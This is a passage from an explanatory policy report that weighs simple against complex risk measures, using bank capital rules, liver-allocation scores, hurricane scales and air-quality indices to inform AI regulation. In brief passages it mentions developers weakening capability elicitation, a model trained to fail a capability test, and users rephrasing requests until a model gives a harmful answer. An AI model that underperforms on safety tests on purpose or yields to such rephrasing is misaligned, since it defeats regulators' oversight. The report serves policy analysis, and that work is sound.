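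### How much the bank tests prove

The measure that predicted worse was not very complex, because banks still reported their 2006 ratios under Basel I, which had only a few risk categories. Aikman and colleagues therefore compared a few crude risk weights with no weights, and acknowledged that they could not test Basel II's internal models this way.

The result also reverses in some groups of banks. Haldane and Madouros repeated their comparison with about 8,500 American banks, most of them small, of which 442 failed. The risk-weighted ratio predicted failure, but the leverage ratio did not do so reliably. They suggested that small banks may have simpler risks that are easier to weight correctly, or that the leverage ratio may have become less informative because American regulators already enforced a minimum, which gave banks a reason to hold riskier assets for the same amount of capital.

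The second explanation is an example of Goodhart's law, and Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) found more evidence for it among 76 large banks worldwide. The leverage ratio was the best single predictor overall, and the risk-weighted ratio, which regulators had relied on before the crisis, was the worst of the three they tested. In North America, where regulators had also limited leverage, the risk-weighted ratio did better than the leverage ratio. Buckmann and colleagues note that regional differences in risk could also explain this. If Goodhart's law is the reason, tests on old data will overstate how well any measure will predict once regulators start to use it. This would apply to both training compute and benchmark averages.

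Cutoffs may work less well for small firms than for large ones. In *Measure for measure*, Saunders and Willison (2021) studied 118 UK-focused banks with assets from £3 million to more than £1 trillion. They set separate cutoffs for large and small banks, but cutoffs strict enough to catch most of the banks that got into trouble still gave far more false alarms for small banks. Adding supervisors' scores for the quality of a bank's management improved predictions for small banks but not for large ones. An AI regulator might similarly need expert judgment for small specialised models, such as those that design proteins, even if a numerical cutoff worked well for the largest general models.

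Whether a bank failed is partly a matter of judgment, because governments rescued large banks and few technically defaulted. Aikman and colleagues started from an existing list of failures and changed the status of five banks on it. The failures also came from a single crisis, so a measure that worked in 2008 might not work in a crisis with a different cause.

The bank results support crude measures such as compute thresholds less than they may seem to. The leverage ratio is simple because it leaves out risk weights, but it still measures something directly relevant, the share of its assets that a bank can lose before its capital runs out. A ratio of 4% means the same loss in any year, whereas the same amount of training compute produces more capability every year. A plain average of benchmark scores would be a closer equivalent of the leverage ratio. Nobody can calculate a hit rate for the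 10^25 threshold, because there is no list of models that did and did not cause a catastrophe.

Bank regulators have since moved part of the way back towards simpler rules. *Regulatory complexity, uncertainty and systemic risk* (Trapanese) describes the final version of Basel III as a step towards simplicity.

### Why a cruder formula can win

Anyone who builds a formula with many weights has to estimate them from past cases. With few cases, the estimates partly reflect accidents that will not happen again, a problem that statisticians call overfitting. Aikman and colleagues explain it by splitting a formula's expected error into three parts:

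prediction error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the error caused by a formula being too simple to match reality. Variance is how much the predictions would change if the formula were fitted to a different sample. Noise is error that no formula can remove. Adding detail to a formula usually reduces bias and increases variance, so it improves predictions only if bias falls more than variance rises.

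One of their examples is estimating the pattern of London temperatures over a year from 30 noisy daily readings. The true pattern is a cubic curve, whose equation uses powers of the date up to three. A curve with powers up to two predicted the pattern better than one with powers up to ten. Only the more complex curve could in principle have matched the true pattern exactly, but with 30 readings it fit the noise.

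Haldane and Madouros found the same effect in predicting bank failures. They fitted a model with five kinds of indicator (capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity) to random samples of American banks, then used it to predict which of 4,279 other banks would fail. With samples of 100 banks, the model did worse than assuming that every bank had the same chance of failure. With samples of 1,000, it did better than that assumption but still worse than a model that used only liquidity, meaning the share of a bank's assets that were cash or easy to sell.

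A changing environment makes overfitting worse because old cases stop being relevant. Aikman and colleagues simulated this using companies' default rates from 1920 to 2011. Basel II's models were supposed to leave a bank short of capital only once in 1,000 years. When the simulated bank estimated default rates from the previous five years, it fell short ten times as often, because a few calm years lowered its estimates before defaults rose again.

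In the simulation, banks with fixed risk weights never had a capital shortfall, although they held about 50% more capital than banks using models. Aikman and colleagues then scaled down one set of fixed weights to require the same average capital as the models, and it still did better. The models needed about 20 years of data to reach their target. They clearly did better only for the riskiest loans, where they led to far fewer shortfalls than fixed weights, partly because they required two to three times as much capital.

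AI regulators would have to estimate weights in even worse conditions. Only a few dozen leading models appear each year, and developers changed their training methods substantially between 2023 and 2026. Data from 20 years of AI development would mostly describe obsolete systems.

### Equal weights and their limits

One response to unreliable weights is to weight every factor equally. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared equal weighting with regression, the usual method of finding the weights that best fit past cases. The formulas combined information such as test scores and grades, all put on a common scale. The table shows how strongly the predictions correlated with actual outcomes.

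| Outcome to predict | Cases | Factors | Human judges | Equal weights | Regression on the cases it was fitted to | Regression on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis | 861 | 11 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' first-year grades | 90 | 10 | 0.33–0.37 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Faculty's later ratings of graduate students | 111 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.38 |

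Regression always did best on the cases it was fitted to, but in the two student examples it predicted worse than equal weights on new cases. In the study of 861 patients, it kept its full advantage on new cases. Dawes concluded that regression needs 15 to 20 cases per factor before it beats equal weights. The patient study had 78 per factor and the grades study had 9. The ratings study had 37, but the weights came from half the sample, or about 18 cases per factor.

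Equal weights work because moderately different weights often produce similar rankings. Suppose one formula counts mathematics twice as much as programming and another does the reverse. If the two skills are unrelated, the two scores have a correlation of 0.80. If the skills have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the scores rises to 0.93. But if people who are good at one skill tend to be bad at the other, with a correlation of −0.5, the correlation between the scores falls to 0.50 and the choice of weights matters a lot.

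*Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) calculates how much predictive accuracy a formula typically loses by using equal weights. Suppose *k* unrelated factors on a common scale have true weights spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, and a formula uses 0.5 for all of them. The average squared error in each weight is 0.5² ÷ 12, or 1/48, so the formula explains *k*/48 less of the variation in the outcome than the true weights would. With three factors, that is about 6% of the variation. Wainer's published figure is *k*/96 because his calculation leaves out a factor of two.

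These results depend on several conditions. People must know whether each factor makes the outcome more or less likely, and the factors should generally rise and fall together. None should matter far more than the rest. Regression is likely to predict better when there is plenty of data from a stable environment, and some researchers think it usually does anyway. Dana and Dawes (2004) recommended simple weights in almost every situation a social scientist would meet. Nelson (2018), in *Simpler Isn't Better*, reran part of that study with values more plausible for social science and often got quite different results. *Simpler Isn't Better* recommends giving up regression only in the very rare cases where researchers already know a lot about how the factors are related.

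Dawes also discussed cases in which nobody can measure the outcome. A university that wanted to admit students who will have fulfilling careers would have to wait at least 20 years to find out who they were. Without that data it can't use regression, but it can still add up test scores, grades and references. In another example, Denver officials could not agree in 1974 on how to weigh a police bullet's ability to stop an attacker, the injury it caused and the danger to bystanders. Two researchers suggested equal weights and found a bullet that was better at stopping attackers and less likely to cause injury than the one in use. The city council and the other parties accepted it.

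This part of the research is the closest to AI. The composite score that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed used 33 models and four benchmarks. At about eight models per benchmark, Dawes's rule would favour equal weights even if there were an outcome to predict. The method has no such outcome, because it doesn't involve comparing the scores with any harm. Scores on the different benchmarks also tend to rise and fall together. A plain average is therefore easy to defend as a measure of general capability.

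An equally weighted average of test scores is harder to defend as a measure of danger, because one test of a dangerous skill would count for little among many general ones. Dawes also judged formulas by correlation, which suits a university choosing the best applicants from a pool. He told critics that most social choices involve this kind of selection. A capability threshold compares each model with a fixed value, so the scores must do more than rank models reliably.

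### A formula for allocating donor livers

Before 2002, American hospitals used the Child-Turcotte-Pugh score to sort patients with chronic liver disease into three categories of severity. *Validation of the Model of End-Stage Liver Disease for Liver Transplant Allocation* reports that many patients fell into each category, and that time on the waiting list determined priority within it. Waiting time was easy to understand but predicted poorly who would die first. *Revision of MELD to Include Serum Albumin Improves Prediction of Mortality* explains that the score also depended partly on doctors' assessments of fluid in the abdomen and of confusion caused by liver failure.

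In 2000 the US health department ordered an end to the emphasis on waiting time. In February 2002 the organisation that manages the waiting list adopted the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, or MELD. Researchers had developed it to predict survival after a different liver procedure, and a 2001 study validated it for patients with end-stage disease, according to *The Impact of the MELD Score on Liver Transplant Allocation and Results*. The formula is

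MELD = 10 × (0.957 × ln creatinine + 0.378 × ln bilirubin + 1.120 × ln INR + 0.643).

Creatinine is a sign of how well the kidneys work, bilirubin is a waste product that a healthy liver removes, and INR measures how slowly blood clots. A patient with creatinine of 2 mg/dL, bilirubin of 5 mg/dL and an INR of 2 has a score of about 27. Patients with higher scores are more likely to die within three months and generally get transplants sooner.

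Fewer patients died while waiting for a liver after MELD was introduced. *The Optimum Level of MELD to Minimize the Mortality* reports that these deaths fell by 3.5% in the United States, with no change in early survival after transplants, even though the recipients were sicker. *Experience Since MELD Implementation* reports that deaths on one European centre's waiting list fell from 18% in the year before MELD to 10% in the year after. These comparisons can't separate the effect of the formula from other changes in medicine, but they match what doctors expected from giving livers to the sickest patients first.

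The formula also put women at a disadvantage. Women have less muscle on average, so they produce less creatinine and get lower scores for the same kidney function. With the same kidney function but a creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL, the patient who scored 27 would score about 25. According to *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation*, the version of MELD used before 2023 underestimated women's risk by up to 2.4 points. *GEMA-Na and MELD 3.0 severity scores to address sex disparities* says that MELD created a disparity that had not existed before. *Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents* cites figures showing that MELD widened an existing disparity, with women's transplant rates 9% below men's before MELD and 14% below afterwards.

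The US adopted a revised formula, MELD 3.0, in July 2023. It gives women 1.3 extra points, limits the effect of very high creatinine and adds albumin, a blood protein. The original formula left albumin out, perhaps because it was also developed from too small a sample to show albumin's effect. The revision moved 15% of women and 4% of men into more accurate risk groups.

Overall accuracy hardly changed. When one patient dies within three months and another survives, MELD 3.0 gives the higher score to the one who dies in 86.9% of cases, compared with 86.2% for the previous version, according to *From MASLD to MELD 3.0*. Fairer predictions did not by themselves make outcomes fairer. *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation* found that the change had not improved survival for women on the waiting list, though men's survival also fell in that period, so other causes may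 have been at work.

MELD is hard for a layperson to interpret but easy for a professional to check. It uses blood tests that doctors already ordered routinely, and two hospitals with the same results will calculate the same score. If a patient complained to a court about being passed over for a transplant, the judge could recalculate the score from the laboratory record without deciding how ill the patient was. Doctors could still criticise the formula itself, but researchers could address that separately by counting deaths. MELD has only three inputs, so its success doesn't support using a formula with thousands.

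A composite capability score could have some of the same advantages if the tests and weights were public and everyone ran the tests in the same way. But its inputs would be less reliable, because a model's score can change by ten points depending on the software around it, while a blood test has a standard procedure. The greater difference is that mistakes would be harder to discover. Researchers could see within months which patients had died, and so find that the formula underestimated women's risk of dying. If a composite score underrated models that were good at designing viruses, the regulator might not find out until somebody used one for that purpose.

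### How firms get around each kind of rule

A simple cutoff gives firms a reason to stay just below it, even if they give up growth to do so. Many French labour laws apply only to firms with at least 50 employees, and the economists Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen found that French firms cluster just under that size.

An AI developer might give up very little capability by staying just under the European threshold. Suppose it planned to use 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and stopped at 9.9 × 10^24. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, its model would score about 0.018 units lower, which is less than 2% of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The European rules make this less rewarding, because the Commission can still designate the model. Clustering below the threshold would be harder to detect than in France, where economists had data on a large number of firms. If 3 of 30 AI models were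 just below a threshold, that could easily be a coincidence.

A different weakness of the leverage ratio is that a bank can take more risk without changing it. If the bank sells government bonds and makes risky loans with the money, its total assets stay the same. Risk weights are supposed to prevent this, but banks that estimate the risks themselves can understate them. Behn, Haselmann and Vig found evidence that banks do this in their internal risk models.

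Under Basel II's formula for company loans, which Aikman and colleagues reproduce, a bank can hold less capital if it understates the risk of default. Take a £100 loan that lasts two and a half years and would lose 45% of its value in a default. The bank needs about £7.39 of capital if it estimates a 1% chance of default each year, but about £5.57, a quarter less, if it reports 0.5%. With 100 such loans, the bank would expect one default a year at the true rate of 1% and one every two years at the reported rate, so a supervisor could wait many years for clear evidence that the estimate was too low.

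The weights on mortgages fell much further. Some European banks' models gave them a risk weight of only 5%, compared with 50% under Basel I. With a minimum capital requirement of 8%, this reduced the capital needed for a £100 mortgage from £4 to 40p. Some of the fall may have been justified, since many mortgages are very safe, but Sweden and Norway proposed minimum weights of 15% and 35%.

AI companies that test their own models have similar freedom, since weak elicitation can lower a score without anyone falsifying a result. Bank supervisors can eventually compare a bank's estimates with the number of borrowers who default, while an AI regulator can't wait for a catastrophe to find out whether a company's test was too weak. But the regulator can rerun the test on the same model with better methods, which a bank supervisor can't do with a loan.

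## What do people understand when a risk is reduced to a number, grade or colour?

A measure can predict well and still mislead the people who read it. People usually learn quickly whether a high score is good or bad, and some act on it, but they often miss what the score leaves out. The American hurricane scale, a well-studied example, ranks storms by wind, although water kills far more people.

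### A hurricane scale without water

The Saffir-Simpson scale rates hurricanes from Category 1, which starts at sustained winds of 74 miles per hour, to Category 5. Herbert Saffir, an engineer, and Robert Simpson, who directed the US National Hurricane Center, developed it around 1970. According to *The growing inadequacy of an open-ended Saffir–Simpson hurricane wind scale* (Wehner and Kossin, 2024), the original scale drew on wind, air pressure and storm surge, seawater that a storm pushes onto land.

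Each hurricane category used to come with an expected surge height, which was often wrong. Surge depends on a storm's size, movement and air pressure as well as its strength, according to Maritime Professional's *NOAA to Use New Hurricane Wind Scale* (2010), and also on the slope of the seabed near the coast, according to the National Park Service. Charley, a small Category 4 storm, brought a surge of 6 to 8 feet to Florida in 2004, while Ike, a huge Category 2 storm, brought 15 to 20 feet to Texas in 2008. In 2010 the National Weather Service dropped the surge heights and kept the wind speeds. Chris Landsea, who led the revision, wanted to end confusion over predictions that did not match what happened at landfall, according to CBS News' *Hurricane Categories Revised to Lessen Confusion*.

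The new scale was more accurate about what it measured, but it left out the main causes of death. Surge accounts for 49% of deaths in US hurricanes, rain for 27% and wind for only 8%, according to research cited in *An experimental test of risk perceptions under a new hurricane classification system* (Mol, Bloemendaal and colleagues, 2025). Florence came ashore in 2018 as a Category 1 hurricane, caused severe flooding and killed 55 people. Sandy had only Category 1 strength in 2012 but produced a surge of up to 3.9 metres. The older version of the scale, which included surge, had not solved this problem either. Katrina was rated Category 3 under that version in 2005, and more than 1,800 people died.

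Forecasters publish separate warnings about surge and rain. But "frequently, people use the storm's category to decide whether to evacuate," the hurricane researcher Jennifer Collins says in Guzzo's *USF professor leads push for hurricane scale to include storm surge*. Collins and colleagues surveyed people after two hurricanes in 2020, and several said they normally left home only for Category 3 or above. Many were surprised by the rain from one of the storms, Sally, a Category 2 hurricane that dropped about 30 inches.

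The category numbers also look evenly spaced, and most people think damage rises by the same amount from one to the next, when it rises much faster at the top. Because Category 5 has no upper limit, it covers storms of very different strength. Wehner and Kossin considered adding a Category 6, since the strongest storms are getting stronger as the climate warms. Saturated AI benchmarks have a similar problem, because models of different ability all score near the maximum.

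### Testing a scale with all three hazards

The Tropical Cyclone Severity Scale (TCSS), which Collins helped to develop, rates wind, surge and rain separately from 1 to 5, then combines them into an overall category that is never lower than the highest of the three ratings. If two hazards share a category of 3 or higher, the overall category goes up by one. The maximum is 6, for storms with two Category 5 hazards, or with one Category 5 hazard and two Category 4 hazards.

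The TCSS requires forecasters to estimate each hazard for the particular storm, whereas the original Saffir-Simpson scale inferred surge from wind. When its designers applied the TCSS to hurricanes that reached land between 1996 and 2018, 31% moved up by at least two categories. Debby, a slow Category 1 storm that flooded parts of Florida, would have been a Category 3, according to Belcher (2025).

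The table shows four of the invented storms that Mol and colleagues used in an experiment, each with a real storm that had a similar mix of hazards. The column of averages is added for comparison.

| Storm | Wind | Surge | Rain | Saffir-Simpson category | Average of the three | TCSS category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nu (like Florence) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3.3 | 5 |
| Phi (like Katrina) | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3.3 | 5 |
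| Theta (like Wilma) | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.7 | 6 |
| Tau (like Fran) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.0 | 3 |

Averaging would improve on wind alone for Nu, but it would still rate Nu and Phi as middling storms even though each has a Category 5 hazard. It would also rate Tau lower than the current scale does.

In autumn 2024 Mol and colleagues showed warnings about ten such storms to 4,000 people in coastal states exposed to hurricanes. Everyone saw the same wind speeds, surge heights and rainfall. About half also saw the Saffir-Simpson category, while the others saw the TCSS category and a rating for each hazard. After each warning, participants had to name the storm's main hazard. The TCSS group got 3.7 out of 10 right on average, compared with 1.3 for the Saffir-Simpson group. The marking was strict, because some storms had two equally severe hazards but only one accepted answer. With more generous marking,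 the average across both groups rose from 2.5 to 5, and the TCSS group still did better.

The effect on evacuation was smaller and went in both directions. Participants rated how likely they were to leave on a scale from 1 to 5. For the four storms that the TCSS placed at least two categories higher, the average rose from 4.1 to 4.3. For the two storms with the same category on both scales, it fell from 3.1 to 2.7, which the researchers had not expected. They suggest that an 8-foot surge sounds frightening on its own, but less so when it is labelled as only Category 2.

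It is better for people to stay home for mild storms and leave for severe ones, since unnecessary evacuations are expensive and make people less willing to leave next time. But the TCSS also reduced evacuation intent for Category 3 storms, the level at which many people decide to go. The experiment measured intentions about hypothetical storms, so it can't show how many people would leave in a real one. If a regulator sorted AI models into bands, people could react the same way, because "level 2 of 5" may worry them less than a description of what the model did in the test.

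### The worst reading or the average

The US Air Quality Index also reduces several hazards to one figure, and it uses the worst one. The Environmental Protection Agency converts the concentration of each pollutant into a sub-index, using bands based on health effects. Within a band, the conversion is a straight line:

sub-index = *I*₁ + (*C* − *C*₁) × (*I*₂ − *I*₁) ÷ (*C*₂ − *C*₁),

where *C* is the measured concentration, *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the ends of the band, and *I*₁ and *I*₂ are the index values at those ends. For fine particles, concentrations from 55.5 to 125.4 micrograms per cubic metre correspond to index values from 151 to 200. A reading of 90 therefore gives a sub-index of about 175. The highest sub-index becomes the index for the day and determines the colour.

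Suppose the other sub-indices that day are 40 for ozone, 15 for nitrogen dioxide, 10 for carbon monoxide and 5 for sulphur dioxide. The index is 175, which is red and means "unhealthy". The average of the five would be 49, which is green and means "good". That average would be badly misleading, because low levels of the other four pollutants don't help someone who is breathing the particles.

Taking the worst value works here because the sub-indices share a scale, on which 150 is meant to signal similar concern for ozone and particles. AI tests have no such common scale, and nobody has established which score on a hacking test is as worrying as a given score on a biology test. A regulator would have to judge which scores are equivalent before it could take the worst result. Averaging requires a similar judgment, though equal weights make it less obvious.

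Reporting only the worst value also hides combinations. A city with one sub-index of 175 gets the same colour as a city with three at that level, even if the mixture is more harmful. The TCSS accounts for this by moving a storm up a category when two serious hazards are equally bad.

False alarms are a bigger problem for AI. If a harmless model has a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent tests, it has a 40% chance of failing at least one. When a rating is based on the worst result, adding tests therefore makes it harsher even if the models are no more dangerous. A regulator that uses the worst result should demand stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows. Averaging the results would dilute a single dangerous one.

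### Grades in windows and colours at airports

In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades near the entrance, with an A for an inspection score of at least 90 out of 100. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers became more responsive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. The study became a standard example of how a simple public grade can improve safety.

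In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined whether grading had reduced illness, using more hospital data and records of illnesses that doctors must report. They found that the fall in illness could not be attributed to grading. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before grading began, so hospital admissions would have fallen afterwards anyway. They also found the same apparent benefit in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

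The remaining evidence shows that restaurants and inspectors responded to the grades, but not that fewer people got ill. Higher scores could mean that kitchens became cleaner, or that inspectors became reluctant to give an 89, which would deny a restaurant an A. A regulator that graded AI models would have to watch for the same pressure on its evaluators.

The American terror alert did even less to change people's behaviour in useful ways. The government introduced five colours in 2002, from green for low risk to red for severe. In nine years the national level never fell below yellow, and air travel stayed at orange from 2006 onwards. Officials chose the colour by judgment and could not show the public the intelligence behind it. People also couldn't learn from the colour what to do differently. In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security replaced it with written alerts, in which it describes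 the threat where possible, advises people how to respond and gives an end date.

Ease of reading is only a small part of legibility. An air quality colour changes with the weather and comes with advice, such as exercising indoors, and anyone with the measurements can recalculate it. The terror alert colour was just as easy to read but had none of these features.

### How people react to a range

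Agencies often leave out the uncertainty around a number because they fear that admitting it will make people trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether this happens in five experiments with 5,780 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In one experiment, participants read that the UK had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. One group saw only that figure, a second also saw a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third also read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

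On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague statement. The difference between the first two could have been due to chance. Across the four online experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary) and a vague statement lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number, while the vague statement lowered it by 0.21.

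In van der Bles and colleagues' fifth experiment, 1,531 people answered questions after reading an article about unemployment on the BBC News website. Some had read that the rate was 3.9%, and others that it was "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers who saw the range considered the figure slightly less certain, but they trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as the others did. Adding only the word "estimated" made no significant difference to readers' answers.

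Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger study during the pandemic, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023). They told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a vague statement lowered it by 0.26. Only the vague statement reduced trust in the source, by 0.12 points. In a second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, a range had no significant effect on trust, whether the figure described current deaths or a forecast.

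Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and similarly found no overall change in trust in the source when uncertainty was communicated. Most of those studies used fictitious communicators, so they are weaker evidence about a regulator that people already like or dislike. An average can also hide opposing reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier studies in which 25–49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

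The kind of uncertainty also matters. In Guo, Liu and Chen's *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (2025), admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility, while reporting disagreement among experts had a small negative effect. Experts often disagree about AI, and two panels could look at the same results and differ over whether a model has crossed a red line.

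The evidence on understanding is less encouraging than the evidence on trust. Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty*, gave American and Norwegian adults summaries of a real trial of whether wearing glasses prevents COVID-19. Some summaries included a margin of error. The margin helped, but only 21% to 36% of the people who saw it, depending on the version, correctly understood how uncertain the result was, compared with 0% to 4% of those who didn't see it.

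People also pay little attention to how wide a range is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around the unemployment figure, it made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the figure was. They suggest that readers without context can't tell a wide range from a narrow one. Someone who saw METR's range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 might therefore realise that the estimate was uncertain without realising how little could be concluded from it. A regulator could help by stating the consequence directly, for example that the result is too uncertain to show whether the model is above the legal limit.

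These findings are a reason to avoid some of the wording in AI companies' safety documents. Anthropic, for example, stated its conclusion about Mythos 5.1 and novel weapons "with some uncertainty", and in the experiments this kind of vague statement reduced trust the most. Companies can give a range for an individual test score, but they can't easily give one for an overall judgment that combines tests, expert opinion and guesses about attackers, so the vague wording may be the honest choice. They could still say which result would have changed their conclusion.

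Leaving out uncertainty may also reduce trust later. Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024) describes the argument that officials overstated their confidence during the pandemic and lost public trust when the evidence changed. AI evaluators often revise their results, so they have particular reason to worry about this.

### Letter grades for AI models

The EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index, a public website from September 2026, applies several of these ideas to AI. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues built it from 1,188 questions in 19 public benchmarks and used it to grade 18 models (*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, 2026). It covers four risks from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. A high score means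 that a model behaved safely, for example by refusing a dangerous request. The index therefore mainly measures how models behave rather than the capabilities that a capability threshold concerns.

Each question appears in several versions. Some reword or reframe the request, one prompts the model to reconsider its answer, and another places the request in a realistic work setting with documents and instructions. Users can choose between the average over all versions and the worst case, which counts only a model's lowest score on each question. Switching to the worst case lowered the models' scores by 14 to 37 points.

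| Model | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.9 | 73.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 35.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 72.3 | 49.3 |

The last three models are practically tied on average, but Llama is about 14 points behind the other two in the worst case. It answers many questions safely in one form and unsafely in another. This matters for misuse because someone who wants a harmful answer can keep rephrasing the question until one version works.

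Chance explains part of the drop. If a model answers safely 90% of the time and its failures are random, it will answer all five versions of a question safely only 59% of the time, even if no wording is especially effective. Worst-case scores are therefore comparable only between models that faced the same number of versions. They are also more sensitive to badly written versions, since a single one can determine a question's score. A human reviewer judged that 83% of 96 sampled versions kept the original harm, but only 67% of those about manipulation did.

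The worst-case setting is less strict than the air quality rule because it takes the worst version of each question but then averages across questions, and averages the four risks to get the overall score. In Emmerson and colleagues' published overview, xAI gets a C+ overall, with a B for cyberattacks and a C− for manipulation. Under the air quality rule, it would get a C− overall.

Letter grades can also exaggerate small differences. Anthropic's overall score of 73.5 earned a B+, while its cyber score of 73.3 earned a B. A difference that small means nothing, but a reader who sees only the letters would think the company did worse on cyberattacks than overall. Displaying the scores next to the letters, as the website does, helps.

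Users can also choose how much a model's capability counts against it. The formula is

score = *s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*,

where *s* is the safety score, *c* is a capability score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and *w* is the weight that the user picks. Suppose one model has a safety score of 85 and a capability score of 60, and another has 60 and 20. With *w* at 0, the first model leads by 85 to 60. With *w* at 0.5, the second leads by 69 to 58. The slider makes it obvious that the ranking depends on a choice, which a single published grade would hide. But a law needs one result for each model, so a regulator would have to fix the setting and defend it.

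Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore the website and then fill in a questionnaire. Twenty said they understood what the score meant, and 20 said they knew whether a high score was good. Only 10 said they understood what the score does not represent. The participants were a small convenience sample, so legislators or judges might respond differently. They also rated their own understanding. A quiz like the one in the hurricane experiment would be a better test, because people who misunderstand a grade often don't realize it.

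## Can a regulator keep a simple rule and a sound measure?

Regulators can partly combine a simple rule with a sound measure. They usually select models with a simple number, then decide what to do about them with a more accurate measure. This reduces testing and false alarms, but it also misses dangerous models more often than either step would alone. Other designs add a second way to catch a model, let officials change the number, or apply the law to companies instead of models.

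### A cheap filter, then a test

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (June 2026) proposes a filter followed by testing. The rules would apply to companies that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the plan, these companies would have to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish a summary of the results and have an independent evaluator review them. The government could block a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. The staged benchmark tests that Hobbhahn and colleagues designed for the EU work similarly, with a cheap exam as the filter.

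A hypothetical example shows what a second stage gains and loses. Suppose developers release 40 models in a year, 10 of them dangerous. A compute filter flags 9 of the dangerous models and 11 harmless ones. The regulator also has a capability test that is right 90% of the time for both dangerous and harmless models, and its errors are independent of the filter's. The table shows the average results.

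| Design | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | False alarms | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 9 | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| Test on all 40 models | 9 | 1 | 3 | 40 |
| Filter, then test | 8.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 20 |
| Filter or test (either is enough) | 9.9 | 0.1 | 12.9 | 20 |

Filtering and then testing misses almost twice as many dangerous models as filtering alone, because either stage can miss one. It restricts 9.9 fewer harmless models but misses 0.9 more dangerous ones. Leaving aside the cost of the tests, that is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous model is less than 11 times as bad as restricting a harmless one. Many people would put the ratio far higher if the danger is a catastrophe.

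Under an "either" rule, the regulator restricts every model that the filter flags and tests the other 20, so a dangerous model escapes restriction only if both the filter and the test miss it. But the regulator also restricts 12.9 harmless models, more than under any other design in the table.

The regulator could also lower the compute threshold that determines which models are tested. If a lower threshold flagged all 10 dangerous models and 20 harmless ones, testing those 30 would catch 9 dangerous models with 2 false alarms. The regulator would miss no more dangerous models than if it tested every model, and would run a quarter fewer tests.

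The assumption of independent errors matters a lot. Suppose one dangerous model is small and specialised, so it uses little compute and does badly on general benchmarks. The filter and the test both miss it, but both catch the other nine. The "either" rule would then catch nine dangerous models, the same number as filtering and then testing. A second measure therefore adds most to an "either" rule when it measures something that compute doesn't reflect.

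### Letting the developer bring the evidence

Under the EU's presumption, a company whose model is above the threshold has to show that the model was wrongly flagged. This saves the regulator work, but it lets the company choose the evidence. In the example, a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing one test. If developers could run three independent tests and submit only the best result, that chance would rise to 27%, and on average about 2.4 of the 9 flagged dangerous models would be cleared instead of 0.9. A regulator can prevent this by making companies register their tests in advance and hand over every result.

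A presumption also gives companies a reason to look for danger, since a developer whose model is above the threshold can get out of the rules only by testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that if a law applied only to models with known dangerous properties, developers would have an incentive not to investigate or disclose them. A presumption gives developers no reason to test models below its threshold, so the EU also needs the Commission's power to designate models.

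### A simple rule as a backstop

A backstop is a simple rule that applies alongside a complex one. Basel III sets a minimum leverage ratio in addition to its risk-weighted capital requirements, so a bank that understates its risks still needs some capital. An AI law could similarly cover any model that exceeds either a capability score or a compute threshold. It would still cover a large model that a company had trained to fail the capability test, but it would also cover large models that lack the capabilities of concern.

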